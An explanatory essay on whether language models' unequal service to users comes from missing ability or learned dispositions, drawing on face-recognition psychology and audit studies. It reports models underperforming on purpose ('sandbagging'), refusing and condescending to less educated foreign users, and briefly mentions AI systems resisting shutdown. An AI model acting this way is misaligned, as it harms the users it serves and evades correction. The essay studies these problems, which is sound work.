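# Competence gaps and learned dispositions in the unequal behaviour of language models

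## What separates a competence gap from a learned disposition?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, serve some people worse than others. Researchers who audit them find differences in how often they answer correctly, how often they refuse, how good their code is, and how well they handle particular dialects and languages. Some of these differences may be competence gaps, meaning that the model lacks the ability to do better. Others may be learned dispositions, tendencies from training to treat some users differently even though the model could serve them just as well. The two can look identical in a model's behaviour, and psychologists have long faced much the same problem in interpreting people's poor test scores.

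In an invented case, an accountant in Leeds asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee while she is on lisinopril, a common blood-pressure tablet. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen can raise her blood pressure and, together with lisinopril, strain her kidneys, and that paracetamol is usually safer. A market trader in Warri, in southern Nigeria, asks the same thing in Nigerian Pidgin and mentions his stall. The chatbot gives him a two-line reply saying that painkillers are generally fine and that he should see a doctor if he is worried.

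The model may have met so little Pidgin in training that it cannot reliably work out what the trader is asking. That would be a competence gap, meaning that the model serves a group worse because it lacks the knowledge or skill the task requires for that group. Or the model may handle Pidgin well but have learned to give short, vague answers to people who seem less educated. That would be a learned disposition, a stable tendency acquired in training to treat some users differently although the model could do the task equally well for them. The trader may also have got a bad answer by chance, since chatbots do not give the same answer every time. Such random variation is a performance factor, which is anything that keeps ability from showing, other than missing ability or a disposition.

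The cue is the part of a prompt that signals who the user is. Here, it is the Pidgin and the mention of the stall. The Pidgin is a difficult case because it signals something about the trader, but the model also has to understand it to help him at all.

### Where an answer comes from

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers build the model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. How much the model can do in Pidgin therefore depends largely on how much Pidgin, or similar text, that body contained. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, refuses and addresses users, typically through example conversations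 and ratings of its replies. Dispositions can arise in pretraining as well as in post-training, the more obvious source, because a model that learns to continue text plausibly may also learn that questions written in a certain way tend to get a certain quality of reply.

Answers vary because the program usually draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose the chance of a good answer to the ibuprofen question is 80% for everyone. If the accountant and the trader each ask once, the chance that only the accountant gets a good answer is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and the chance that exactly one of them does is 32%. Nearly a third of such pairs would therefore look like unequal treatment, even though both users had the same chance of a good answer. Asking more times reduces this noise. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is almost 6 percentage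 points with 100 tries per user and less than 2 with 1,000.

A single bad reply is therefore weak evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed test item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, since the failure may come from unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a scoring error. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as one the model can do only if its probability of success is above a fixed threshold, which rules out lucky guesses. On that view, we should compare the model's probability of success with the accountant and with the trader, and two conversations are too few to estimate those probabilities.

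### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of the language in actual situations. Performance would mirror competence only in an idealised speaker unaffected by memory limits, distraction and slips of the tongue. Real speech is full of false starts, so linguists have to infer the underlying knowledge from it.

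The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb, whereas an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, psychologists remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at puppet shows in which an unsupported object floats, so clumsy hands seem to be the problem. Chimpanzees cannot speak, perhaps because of the shape of their throats, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee named Nim sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone takes a difference that remains after a fair test like this as a sign of a deeper difference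 between the two minds.

Firestone compared people with machines, but the accountant and the trader are using the same machine, which changes the obstacles to look for. An obstacle can explain why the trader did worse only if it affects him more than it affects the accountant. A cap on reply length would be one such obstacle if Pidgin needs more tokens than English to say the same thing.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions avoid the word "knowledge", and with it the possible objection that speaking of a model's competence assumes it can know things as people do. Neither definition requires the system to have a mind, but someone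 has to specify the ideal conditions, and that is most of the practical difficulty.

The best evidence that test conditions matter for language models comes from Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They borrowed from developmental psychology the idea of task demands, which are features of a test that make it harder but are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. They gave 13 openly available models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers), the same problems in a more and a less demanding form. In one problem, someone pays $13 for a coat and a chair, of which the chair is $10 dearer, and the model has to find the price of the coat. In the demanding form, the model had to write out the answer. In the easier form, they only checked whether it gave the right answer ($1.50) a higher probability than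 the tempting wrong one. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it gave the two sentences.

The demanding formats generally gave lower scores, and the loss tended to be greatest in the smallest models. The interaction between size and format was statistically significant in three of the four areas Hu and Frank tested: analogies, word prediction and, only just, grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for trick problems like the one about the coat. One family of models, Pythia, showed little change with size. They also followed a single model through its training and found that it showed ability earlier in the easier formats.

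These are small models by the standards of late 2026, and Hu and Frank tested them before any post-training, so the result is not evidence about dispositions that post-training creates. Its implications for unequal service are indirect but fairly serious. If the model is weaker in Pidgin than in English, it may behave rather like a smaller model in Pidgin, and a fussy answer format could reduce its performance more for the trader than for the accountant. An auditor would then record a larger gap in ability than exists. That is an extrapolation, since Hu and Frank compared models and not groups of users. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), still lists prompt format, tokenization (how the program cuts text into tokens), context length and limits on output among the things that can hide a model's competence.

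Millière and Rathkopf add two more reasons why a model may fail at a task it has the ability to do. First, it may not get enough computation. Many problems that a model gets wrong when it has to answer at once become solvable when it can write out intermediate steps first. Second, one process inside the network may interfere with another. Researchers who trained small networks on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) found that a network could already contain a general method for the sums while leftover memorised answers still caused errors.

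Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers apply the distinction in only one direction. Researchers ask whether a model that succeeds has cheated or memorised, but they tend to conclude that a model that fails lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this one form of anthropocentric bias. Another is to dismiss a model's ability because it works differently from ours. A model that interpreted the trader's question indirectly, through English, would still be competent in Pidgin, as long as the method also worked on new sentences. The opposite mistake, reading human qualities into a machine too easily, is better known. In an audit of unequal service, taking failure at face value leads to too many findings of missing ability, while reading contempt into a curt reply leads to too many findings of prejudice.

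### Tendencies without motives

A learned disposition falls on the performance side of Chomsky's division between competence and performance, along with bad luck and awkward formats. All three stop a model from showing an ability it has. A learned disposition is worth treating separately because it is stable, comes from training, and depends on who the user appears to be.

Philosophers commonly describe a disposition by what would happen under certain conditions. Calling sugar soluble, for example, is closely tied to claiming that it would dissolve if someone put it in water (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Dispositions"). In the same way, a model has a disposition towards users like the trader if its answers would, on average, get better or worse when someone changed the cue but not the task, and if it could have done the task equally well either way. The model need not dislike market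 traders or even represent them as a group. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique of research into whether AI systems scheme, warns against mentalistic language that the evidence does not support, and the warning seems just as apt here.

Summerfield and colleagues also show that a system can have a tendency without the matching ability, or the ability without the tendency. One system might tend to take steps against its own shutdown without knowing which commands would work, while another might prevent a shutdown when asked but never show any inclination to do so otherwise. Developers have begun to report on the two separately. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. Its only test of those behaviours looked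 for statements that contradict what the model has demonstrably learned.

One problem with the definition is that a disposition can be present but masked. *Teleological Dispositions* discusses a poison that is disposed to kill but will not kill someone who takes the antidote. Similarly, if the company that runs the chatbot has added an instruction to treat all users alike, an audit might find no gap, but the unequal treatment could return once someone deletes the instruction.

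Let Q be the share of good answers a user gets over many tries, and let Q* be the share after elicitation, which is prompting or further training meant to bring out the model's best performance. Suppose the accountant's Q is 90% and the trader's is 60%, a gap of 30 points. After elicitation, the figures are 92% and 77%. The remaining 15-point difference is the estimated competence gap. The other 15 points come from a disposition or from performance factors, and telling which requires further tests. A mixed result like this is probably more realistic than a pure one. The least reliable part of the estimate is Q*, because it is only the best result anyone has managed so far.

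*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to distinguish ability from tendency. Test theory commonly gives the probability of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply success depends on the difference between them, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) keeps the result between 0 and 1. In this formula, more ability always makes success more likely, but a language model can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. The paper therefore gives each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and makes the probability of success proportional to σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where θ is now the strength of the tendency. Success is most likely between the limits and becomes less likely on either side.

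In their example, a system that prefers red things has to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a faint preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. In audits of unequal service, a mild disposition should likewise show up mainly where the decision is close. If the model always gives the same stock answer to the trader's question, a tendency to brush him off may never surface. That tendency is more likely to show on a question where the model could reasonably either explain or refer him to a doctor.

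Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also kept their questions easy, so that failures would reflect tendencies rather than missing skill, and found that ability and tendency together predicted a model's results better than either alone. This supports the idea that the two can be measured separately. However, they induced the tendencies themselves, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. Their results don't establish whether the method also works on unintended tendencies that concern groups of users.

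### Does the cause matter?

Everything in a language model is learned, but a learned disposition differs from a competence gap because the model already has the ability to do better. A doctor who never studied Yoruba and a doctor who picked up the habit of rushing Yoruba patients both owe their failings to their training, but only the second could treat the patient properly tomorrow. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws the corresponding line for models, between latent capabilities, which prompting or direct steering of the model's internal state can bring out, and absent ones, which require explicit training. The line is somewhat blurry, because an ability may be partly present and a small amount of training can be hard to classify, but it is still useful because many cases fall well to one side.

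The other objection is moral, and harder to dismiss. The trader's kidneys are at the same risk whatever the reason for his two-line answer. The cause hardly matters when deciding whether he was harmed or whether the company should warn people like him, and an auditor who has found a large gap should not wait until the cause is clear to report it.

Competence gaps and dispositions need different fixes. A competence gap calls for more data or more skill, such as text in Pidgin and medical knowledge that the model can use in it. A disposition calls for changes to post-training. If the model already understands Pidgin, more Pidgin text may not stop it from brushing the trader off. If it does not understand Pidgin, post-training it to answer the trader as fully and confidently as it answers the accountant would produce fluent, detailed advice about a question he did not ask, which would be worse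 for him than "see a doctor". Fixes through post-training also need rechecking, since Summerfield and colleagues note that such training may suppress a behaviour only partially or in a way that is easy to reverse.

The cause also affects where else the problem should appear. If the model is weak in Pidgin, its answers should be worse for everyone who writes in Pidgin, including professors, but not for the trader when he switches to English. If the trader's job triggers a learned disposition, the answers should still be worse when he writes in English, and perhaps also when he asks about tax or law instead of medicine.

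| Explanation | Change only the cue | Ask many times | Change the format or allow more reasoning | Elicit the model's best | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence gap | Gap goes | Gap stays | Gap mostly stays | Gap stays | More data or skill |
| Learned disposition | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap mostly stays | Gap goes | Changed post-training |
| Performance factor: chance | No steady gap | Gap averages out | No steady gap | No steady gap | More answers per question in the audit |
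| Performance factor: awkward format | Gap goes | Gap stays | Gap goes | Gap goes | A better format |

A matched-user test is an audit that keeps the task the same and changes only the signals about the user. For the trader, this would mean sending the accountant's English question with an added line about a stall in Warri. A bad answer would be strong evidence against a missing skill. A good answer would be less conclusive, because a disposition triggered by Pidgin rather than by the stall would also produce it. Elicitation also gives stronger evidence in one direction. If the right prompt makes the gap vanish, the model probably had the ability all along, but a gap that remains may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt yet.

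## How did psychologists separate ability from effort?

People usually recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races. Psychologists call this the other-race effect, and by "race" they mean visually distinct ethnic groups. They have argued for decades about whether people lack the skill to tell the faces apart or just don't try hard enough. That dispute makes the effect the closest human parallel to the trader's two-line answer. *The Effects of Handedness Consistency* (Voss, Corser and colleagues, 2025) reports that meta-analyses find the effect reliable but small. Still, the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people in the United States, has linked it to at least 40% of the DNA exonerations in cases that rested mainly on eyewitnesses.

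On the experience account, the visual system adapts to the faces people see as they grow up and is poorly tuned to the rest, which is the human version of a competence gap. Voss and colleagues cite a study in which Korean adults raised by White adoptive families recognised White faces better than Asian ones, while other Koreans showed the opposite pattern. The motivational account describes something close to a learned disposition. On this account, people could tell the faces of another group apart if they tried, but they stop looking for what makes a face individual once they notice that it belongs to that group.

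The main support for the motivational account comes from an experiment that held race constant. In *The cross-category effect*, Bernstein, Young and Hugenberg (2007) showed White American students White faces, labelling half as students at the participants' own university and half as students at a rival one. The participants remembered the faces from their "own" university better, even though they had the same experience with both kinds of face. So a group label can create a gap in memory without any difference in skill, though this does not show that the other-race effect arises in the same way.

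Kloth, Shields and Rhodes (2014), in *On the Other Side of the Fence*, put university labels on Asian and European faces and found that the labels had no effect on memory. Their 80 participants, half Asian and half European Australian, still recognised own-race faces better. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell studied faces from new ones regardless of how readily they answer "seen before", was 0.68 for own-race faces and 0.52 for other-race faces, where 0 is guessing. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at faces labelled as being from their own university, but they remembered those faces no better.

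### Telling people to try harder

Hugenberg, Miller and Claypool (2007) tried a more direct test. Before showing the faces, they told some participants about the other-race effect and asked them to concentrate on what distinguished one person from another, especially in other-race faces. A few sentences of instruction cannot replace years of experience, so if they close the gap, people must already have had most of the necessary skill. In the original experiment, the gap closed.

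Only two of ten attempts to repeat this result succeeded, according to *Pre-registered Research Grant Report by Tomás A. Palma* (2023). Cruz, Palma and colleagues (2023) then ran two larger, preregistered experiments, described in *Do individuation instructions reduce the cross-race effect?* White participants in the United States (310 after exclusions) and Portugal (293) studied 20 Black and 20 White faces, and half of them received the 2007 instructions. All participants then tried to pick out the studied faces from a set with as many new ones. The other-race effect appeared in both countries, and the instructions did not reduce it in either.

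The same experiments also gave some evidence against the experience account, since participants who reported more contact with Black people did not show a smaller effect. This evidence is weaker than the failure of the instructions, though, because a questionnaire is a crude measure of a lifetime's exposure to faces.

Wan, Crookes and colleagues (2015), in *A cultural setting where the other-race effect on face recognition…*, suggest that the cause of the effect depends on the setting. The evidence for motivation came largely from White Americans looking at Black faces, a setting with a clear difference in status and at least moderate contact. Wan and colleagues instead ran five studies with 480 Asian and Caucasian participants, whose groups were closer in status. Instructions did not help at any level of experience, and the amount of contact predicted the size of the effect. They conclude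 that motivation and contact both contribute, in proportions that vary from place to place. This is sensible, but the American experiment by Cruz and colleagues used White participants and Black faces, the setting where the instructions should have worked.

Tüttenberg and Wiese (2020), in *Recognising other-race faces is more effortful*, got a more encouraging result with 36 White participants and nearly the original wording of the instructions. The gap in d′ between White and East Asian faces was 0.659 without the instructions and 0.471 with them, a 29% reduction that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The 95% interval for the reduction runs from about zero to 0.38, so the instructions may have done nothing or removed over half of the gap. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity suggested that instructed participants put more processing into the East Asian faces they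 later remembered. Tüttenberg and Wiese think that extra effort can partly make up for missing experience. If so, instructions can shrink a gap that lack of effort did not cause.

A gap can also close because the stronger performance gets worse. In *Individuating and categorizing faces*, Guilbert, Kinoshita and Curby (2024) used a task during the study phase, rather than an instruction, to force participants to attend either to each person's identity or to race. Attending to identity did not reduce the other-race effect. Attending to race removed it when the list of faces was short, but only because participants became worse at recognising faces of their own race. Reporting only the difference between own-race and other-race recognition would hide this decline.

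### Time and reported effort

If people neglect other-race faces, they should spend less time on them when they can choose. Crookes and Rhodes, in the *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts* (2016), compared a standard memory test, which showed each face for three seconds, with a version in which Caucasian participants could study each face for as long as they liked. Participants spent no less time on Asian faces than on Caucasian ones, and if anything more, and none reported putting more effort into own-race faces. The extra study time did not remove the other-race effect. Tullis, Benjamin and Liu (2014), in *Self-pacing study of faces of different races*, likewise found across three experiments that the effect persisted when participants controlled their study time.

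People who are exceptionally bad at the task provide similar evidence. CCD's *Specifying the role of expertise in person perception*, a summary of work at an Australian research centre for cognition, reports that about 8% of people are so poor at recognising other-race faces that they would count as face-blind for them. These people tended to have little contact with the other race and to be below average at recognising faces of their own race, but they did not report trying less hard.

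These results count against the simplest motivational account, on which people give other-race faces less time and effort. They count less strongly against an account on which people attend to the wrong things, since someone can look at a face for ten seconds and take in little beyond the fact that it is Asian. Reported effort is also a rather blunt measure. Tüttenberg and Wiese told some participants to try harder with other-race faces, and these participants reported no more effort than the others, although their brain activity differed. Time may also matter more when people have to divide it between faces. When Kloth and colleagues showed eight faces at once for 16 seconds, participants looked more at those of their own race.

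### The argument from correlated scores

Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022), in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, looked for the cause in differences between people. If we process own-race and other-race faces in fundamentally different ways, skill with one should be a poor predictor of skill with the other. They tested 70 Asian and 70 White students at the University of York. In one task, the students judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They saw 90 pairs each of Asian, Black and White faces and didn't have to remember any of them. In another task, they sorted 20 photographs into piles, one for each person.

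Both groups did better with faces of their own race, but students who did well with one race's faces also tended to do well with the other's. The correlation in d′ between Asian and White faces was 0.42 among Asian students and 0.50 among White students. The two groups also found many of the same pairs difficult, with correlations across pairs ranging from 0.38 to 0.91. Neither group consistently spent longer on own-race faces. Wang and colleagues conclude that people use the same perceptual processes for all faces, but that these processes are better tuned to some faces than others.

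The correlations are good evidence against two separate processes. They are much weaker evidence against a lack of effort, and a little algebra shows why. Let A be a person's general skill with faces, L the amount they lose on other-race faces for whatever reason, and e random error. The own-race score is then A + e₁ and the other-race score is A − L + e₂. If L is unrelated to A, the correlation between the scores is

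r = Var(A) / √[(Var(A) + Var(e)) × (Var(A) + Var(L) + Var(e))]

where Var is the variance, or spread, across people. The average of L does not appear in the formula. If everyone loses the same amount through laziness, the correlation is exactly what it would be with no loss at all. Only differences between people in L reduce it, and not by much. With Var(A) and Var(e) both 1, r is 0.50 when L is the same for everyone and 0.41 when L varies as much as skill does. With 70 people, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.09, so one study could easily miss the difference.

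Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. General motivation should make a person better both at seeing that two photographs match and at seeing that they don't, but the two kinds of accuracy showed no reliable positive correlation, and several of the correlations were negative. They conclude that general motivation can't explain the other correlations. That seems too strong, because someone who tends to answer "same" will do well on matching pairs and badly on non-matching pairs. This tendency lowers the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy and could hide the positive effect of motivation.

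Mixed accounts survive partly because the two causes affect each other. Wang and colleagues note that people who are less interested in another group may spend less time with its members, and so never gain the experience. An apparently pure lack of skill in the laboratory could therefore have started as a bias. The kind of contact may also matter. *Positive intergroup contact modulates fusiform gyrus activity to black and white faces* (Farmer, Hewstone and colleagues, 2020), a brain-imaging study of 25 White participants, found that positive and personal contact with Black people predicted responses to Black faces in brain areas that process faces, while the amount of contact did not. In *Creating a cross-race effect inventory to postdict eyewitness accuracy*, measures from both accounts helped to predict eyewitness accuracy, including skill with faces of a particular race and motivation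 to tell White people apart. Overall, experience is the better-supported explanation of the other-race effect, but nobody has shown that motivation contributes nothing.

### Can a model be told to try harder?

A language model does not get bored or lose interest in a user, so it makes no effort in the human sense. But many models write intermediate text, called reasoning, before they answer, and both the amount of reasoning and the length of the answer can vary from user to user. Models also respond to instructions. Suppose we tell the chatbot from the ibuprofen example to answer every user as fully and carefully as it would answer anyone else. If the trader's share of good answers rises from 60% to 88% while the accountant's stays at 90%, the model could evidently understand the trader's Pidgin all along, since the instruction contained no Pidgin or pharmacology.

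As with any attempt at elicitation, a gap that stays open is weaker evidence than one that closes, because the model may ignore the instruction or fail to connect "treat users equally" with its habit of giving some of them two lines. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a competence gap and a disposition are equally likely at the start, and that the instruction would close the gap in half of the cases caused by a disposition and 5% of those caused by a competence gap. If the gap closes, the probability of a disposition rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If it stays open, the probability falls only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or 34%. If the instruction worked on just a fifth of dispositions, a gap that stayed open would lower the probability only to 46%. Further training is a stronger way to bring out ability than a sentence in the prompt.

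Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*. They gave three models the same questions with 18 different user identities, such as a high-school education or a religion, and measured how far performance for each identity was from the average. They then added an instruction discouraging the models from assuming or using the user's identity. On average, the instruction reduced this spread by 11% on a test of common misconceptions, 73% on a hard general-knowledge test and 10% on ambiguous questions. It increased the spread by 32% on a test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

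Almost all of the 73% comes from one model, gpt-oss-20B, whose average deviation fell from 4.5 percentage points to 0.6. The other two barely changed. This is the clearest success for an instruction in the study, and it suggests that gpt-oss could answer the questions for all of these users. Most of the other deviations were below one point before the instruction, so chance could account for much of the change in them. The instruction was also fairly weak, since deleting irrelevant identity details before the model answered reduced the spread by 57% to 89%. An auditor who had tried only the instruction on the harmful requests would have seen the gap grow and might have wrongly ruled out a disposition.

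Even a gap that closes needs two checks. The first is whether the accountant's answers got worse, as participants in the face experiment got worse at faces of their own race. If the accountant's share of good answers falls to 60%, the model treats both users equally but has shown no hidden ability. The second check is to try an instruction that doesn't mention equality, such as "answer in full and check for drug interactions". If this helps the trader just as much, the cause may be a default that suits his messages badly, which is a performance factor, or extra care may be making up for the model's weak Pidgin. A disposition is more likely if general advice leaves the gap open and the instruction about equal treatment closes it. Fixing the answer length is another control. If the trader's answer mentions his kidneys once the model has to write 150 words, the model had the knowledge but omitted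 it from the shorter answer.

Reasoning length in a model seems similar to study time in a person, and *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives the comparison some support. People and six models judged the same content-moderation dilemmas. Where a model used twice as many reasoning tokens, people took about 6% to 21% longer, depending on the model. But this means that length reflects difficulty as much as effort. A model that writes more about the trader's question may find it harder, just as people may look longer at other-race faces because they find them harder.

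*mmPISA-bench* (2026) closely parallels the self-paced face experiments. With the reasoning setting fixed, models wrote much longer reasoning in some of the 43 languages than in others, sometimes with lower accuracy. Claude's output used 2.01 times as many tokens in Thai as in English, which could suggest twice the effort. However, the Thai questions also took 2.71 times as many tokens as the English ones, because the tokenizer cuts Thai text into smaller pieces. If Claude also reasoned in Thai, dividing the first ratio by the second suggests that it wrote about a quarter less than in English, so whether the data suggest more effort or less depends on the unit.

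A fairer comparison would be a matched-user test in English that counts reasoning tokens. Shorter reasoning for the trader would then be a sign of different treatment, but not necessarily of worse service. To find out whether it made his answers worse, we would also have to raise the reasoning setting for both users and see whether his answers became as good as the other user's.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, varied the reasoning setting in this way, although the identities were those of patients, not users. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, some with reasoning and some without. None of 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction for multiple testing, so there was no clear gap for reasoning to close. But switching reasoning on or raising its level changed the treatment of the reference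 patient, a White man, more than any difference in identity did. If a chatbot chooses its own amount of reasoning and uses less for short, informal messages, the trader could get worse advice for that reason alone.

The argument from correlated scores transfers least well to language models. We could give many models the same medical questions in English and in Pidgin and correlate their scores, but models differ in general ability far more than York students do. Strong models would do well in both languages and weak ones badly in both, so the correlation would be high whether the gap came from knowing too little Pidgin or from a habit of dismissing its speakers. In the formula above, raising Var(A) from 1 to 9 gives a correlation of 0.90 when every model loses the same amount in Pidgin and 0.86 when the losses vary.

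## Does the gap remain when only the described user changes?

A matched-user test compares a model only with itself, which avoids the problem of differences between models. For the ibuprofen question, an auditor would send the accountant's wording many times, half with a line about an office in Leeds and half with the line about the stall in Warri. Apart from chance, any difference in the answers must come from the added line.

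The design comes from field experiments on discrimination. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs bearing randomly assigned names. CVs with names common among White Americans received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with names common among Black Americans. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap. The experiment doesn't show exactly what employers reacted to, since a name can suggest social class as well as race.

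With a language model, the test also gives information about ability. Suppose the model warns about the kidneys in 90% of its answers to the accountant, but in only 60% when the same English question mentions the stall. The 90% rate shows that the model can read the question and knows the pharmacology, so missing ability cannot explain the 30-point gap. In the earlier notation, Q* for a question is at least as high as the highest Q for any described user. The line about the stall might still make the answers worse because irrelevant text can distract a model. That would be a performance factor, and an auditor can check for it by adding an equally long line that says nothing about the user's status.

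### Biographies in front of exam questions

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies in front of multiple-choice questions. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B on every question, with and without biographies.

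The idea came from Perez and colleagues (2022), who introduced users as "very educated" or "very uneducated" and looked for what they called sandbagging, where a model endorses misconceptions when the user seems less educated. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that the study used only TruthfulQA, tested no publicly available models and reported no baseline. Without a baseline, a gap could mean that uneducated users got worse answers or that educated users got better ones.

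The new biographies varied education, English proficiency and country. One user is a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston. Another is Jimmy from small-town Texas, who says "I didn't get much schoolin', so my talkin' ain't always proper". Alexei, from a Russian village, likes fishing and old cars and writes in broken English. All three models scored significantly lower on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native speakers than they did with no biography, and the drop was largest for users who were both. Being foreign did not have a consistent effect by itself. Compared with no biography, Claude scored 2 to 6 points lower on TruthfulQA for educated Iranians but 3 to 4 points higher for educated Chinese users.

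The most informative results come from biographies that have the same hobbies and very similar wording but differ in education and country. The table gives the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
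| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude answered 94.8% of the questions correctly for the educated Iranian and 69.3% for the less educated one. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of that difference is under 2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The higher score also shows that Claude could answer nearly all of the questions correctly. GPT-4 showed no reliable gap in this comparison. With a separate set of biographies, its accuracy on SciQ was 2 to 3 points lower for less educated users from all three countries, including the United States.

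Llama's scores also dropped, but the drops don't match the users' education levels. It did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, and its SciQ score didn't drop with another set of biographies, adapted from those of real PhD students. Some detail of the wording probably caused the drop, and that would be a performance factor. An audit that compared only "no biography" with "less educated" would have counted Llama's drop as unequal treatment.

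### Refusals and condescension

Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% with no biography. It refused 3.77% for educated foreign users and 3.01% for less educated Americans, so neither low education nor a foreign background was enough by itself to raise the rate much. GPT-4 and Llama showed no such rise. Across the five less educated Iranian and Chinese users in the detailed results, Claude's accuracy fell by about 11 points on average. Refusals to less educated foreign users rose by about 7 points, so the added refusals probably account for over half of the loss.

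In one case, Claude told a less educated Russian that it was not comfortable discussing bombs, although it correctly answered "nuclear" when the same question came without a biography. It also refused to answer questions about ovulation and nuclear power that it answered for others. These refusals may reflect a stricter threshold for risk with some users rather than an inability to tell risky questions from harmless ones.

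Poole-Dayan and colleagues annotated the refusals by hand and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, against less than 1% for highly educated users. The 43.74% is the study's most quoted figure, and it is easy to misread because it appears to be a share of the refusals, not of all Claude's answers. If it holds for less educated foreign users, whose refusal rate was 10.9%, then about 4.8% of their questions (0.109 × 0.4374) met with a condescending refusal. The denominator is still a little uncertain, because the published examples of condescension include replies that answer the question. One addresses Alexei by name, in mock-Russian English, and correctly tells him that the diagram is a bar graph.

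Some of the other examples suggest a different explanation, that Claude took the biography as a part to play. Asked about inflation, it apparently answered as the villager: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". The prompt made this mistake easy because it was a first-person biography followed directly by a question. If Claude was imitating a villager who knows nothing about inflation, the format of the test caused some of the gap. But other refusals address the user, such as one saying that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Those fit a learned disposition much better. Counting the two kinds separately would have given a better estimate of how much of the gap was unequal treatment.

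The exaggerated biographies weaken the case in another way. Few people describe their schooling, accent and hobbies before asking a science question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unusual and that the biographies, most of which a language model generated, tend towards caricature. Everyday cues might therefore have a much smaller effect. The biographies with matching hobbies address some of the confounding, but they do not make the cue more natural.

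Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers during post-training may prefer answers that confirm their beliefs, so models learn to give less accurate answers to less educated users. Post-training might also reward models for refusing to answer users who appear at risk of being misled. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them.

### Do newer models do the same?

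Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in March 2026, but they tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones. More recent evidence is mixed, and much of it suggests smaller effects.

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, gave 1,055 programming problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared a neutral prompt with prompts describing the user as one of 18 developers, who differed in nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender (man, woman or non-binary) and experience (one or seven years). They had tried five ways of presenting the user and kept the one that produced the most references to the user's identity, which should have made an effect easier to detect.

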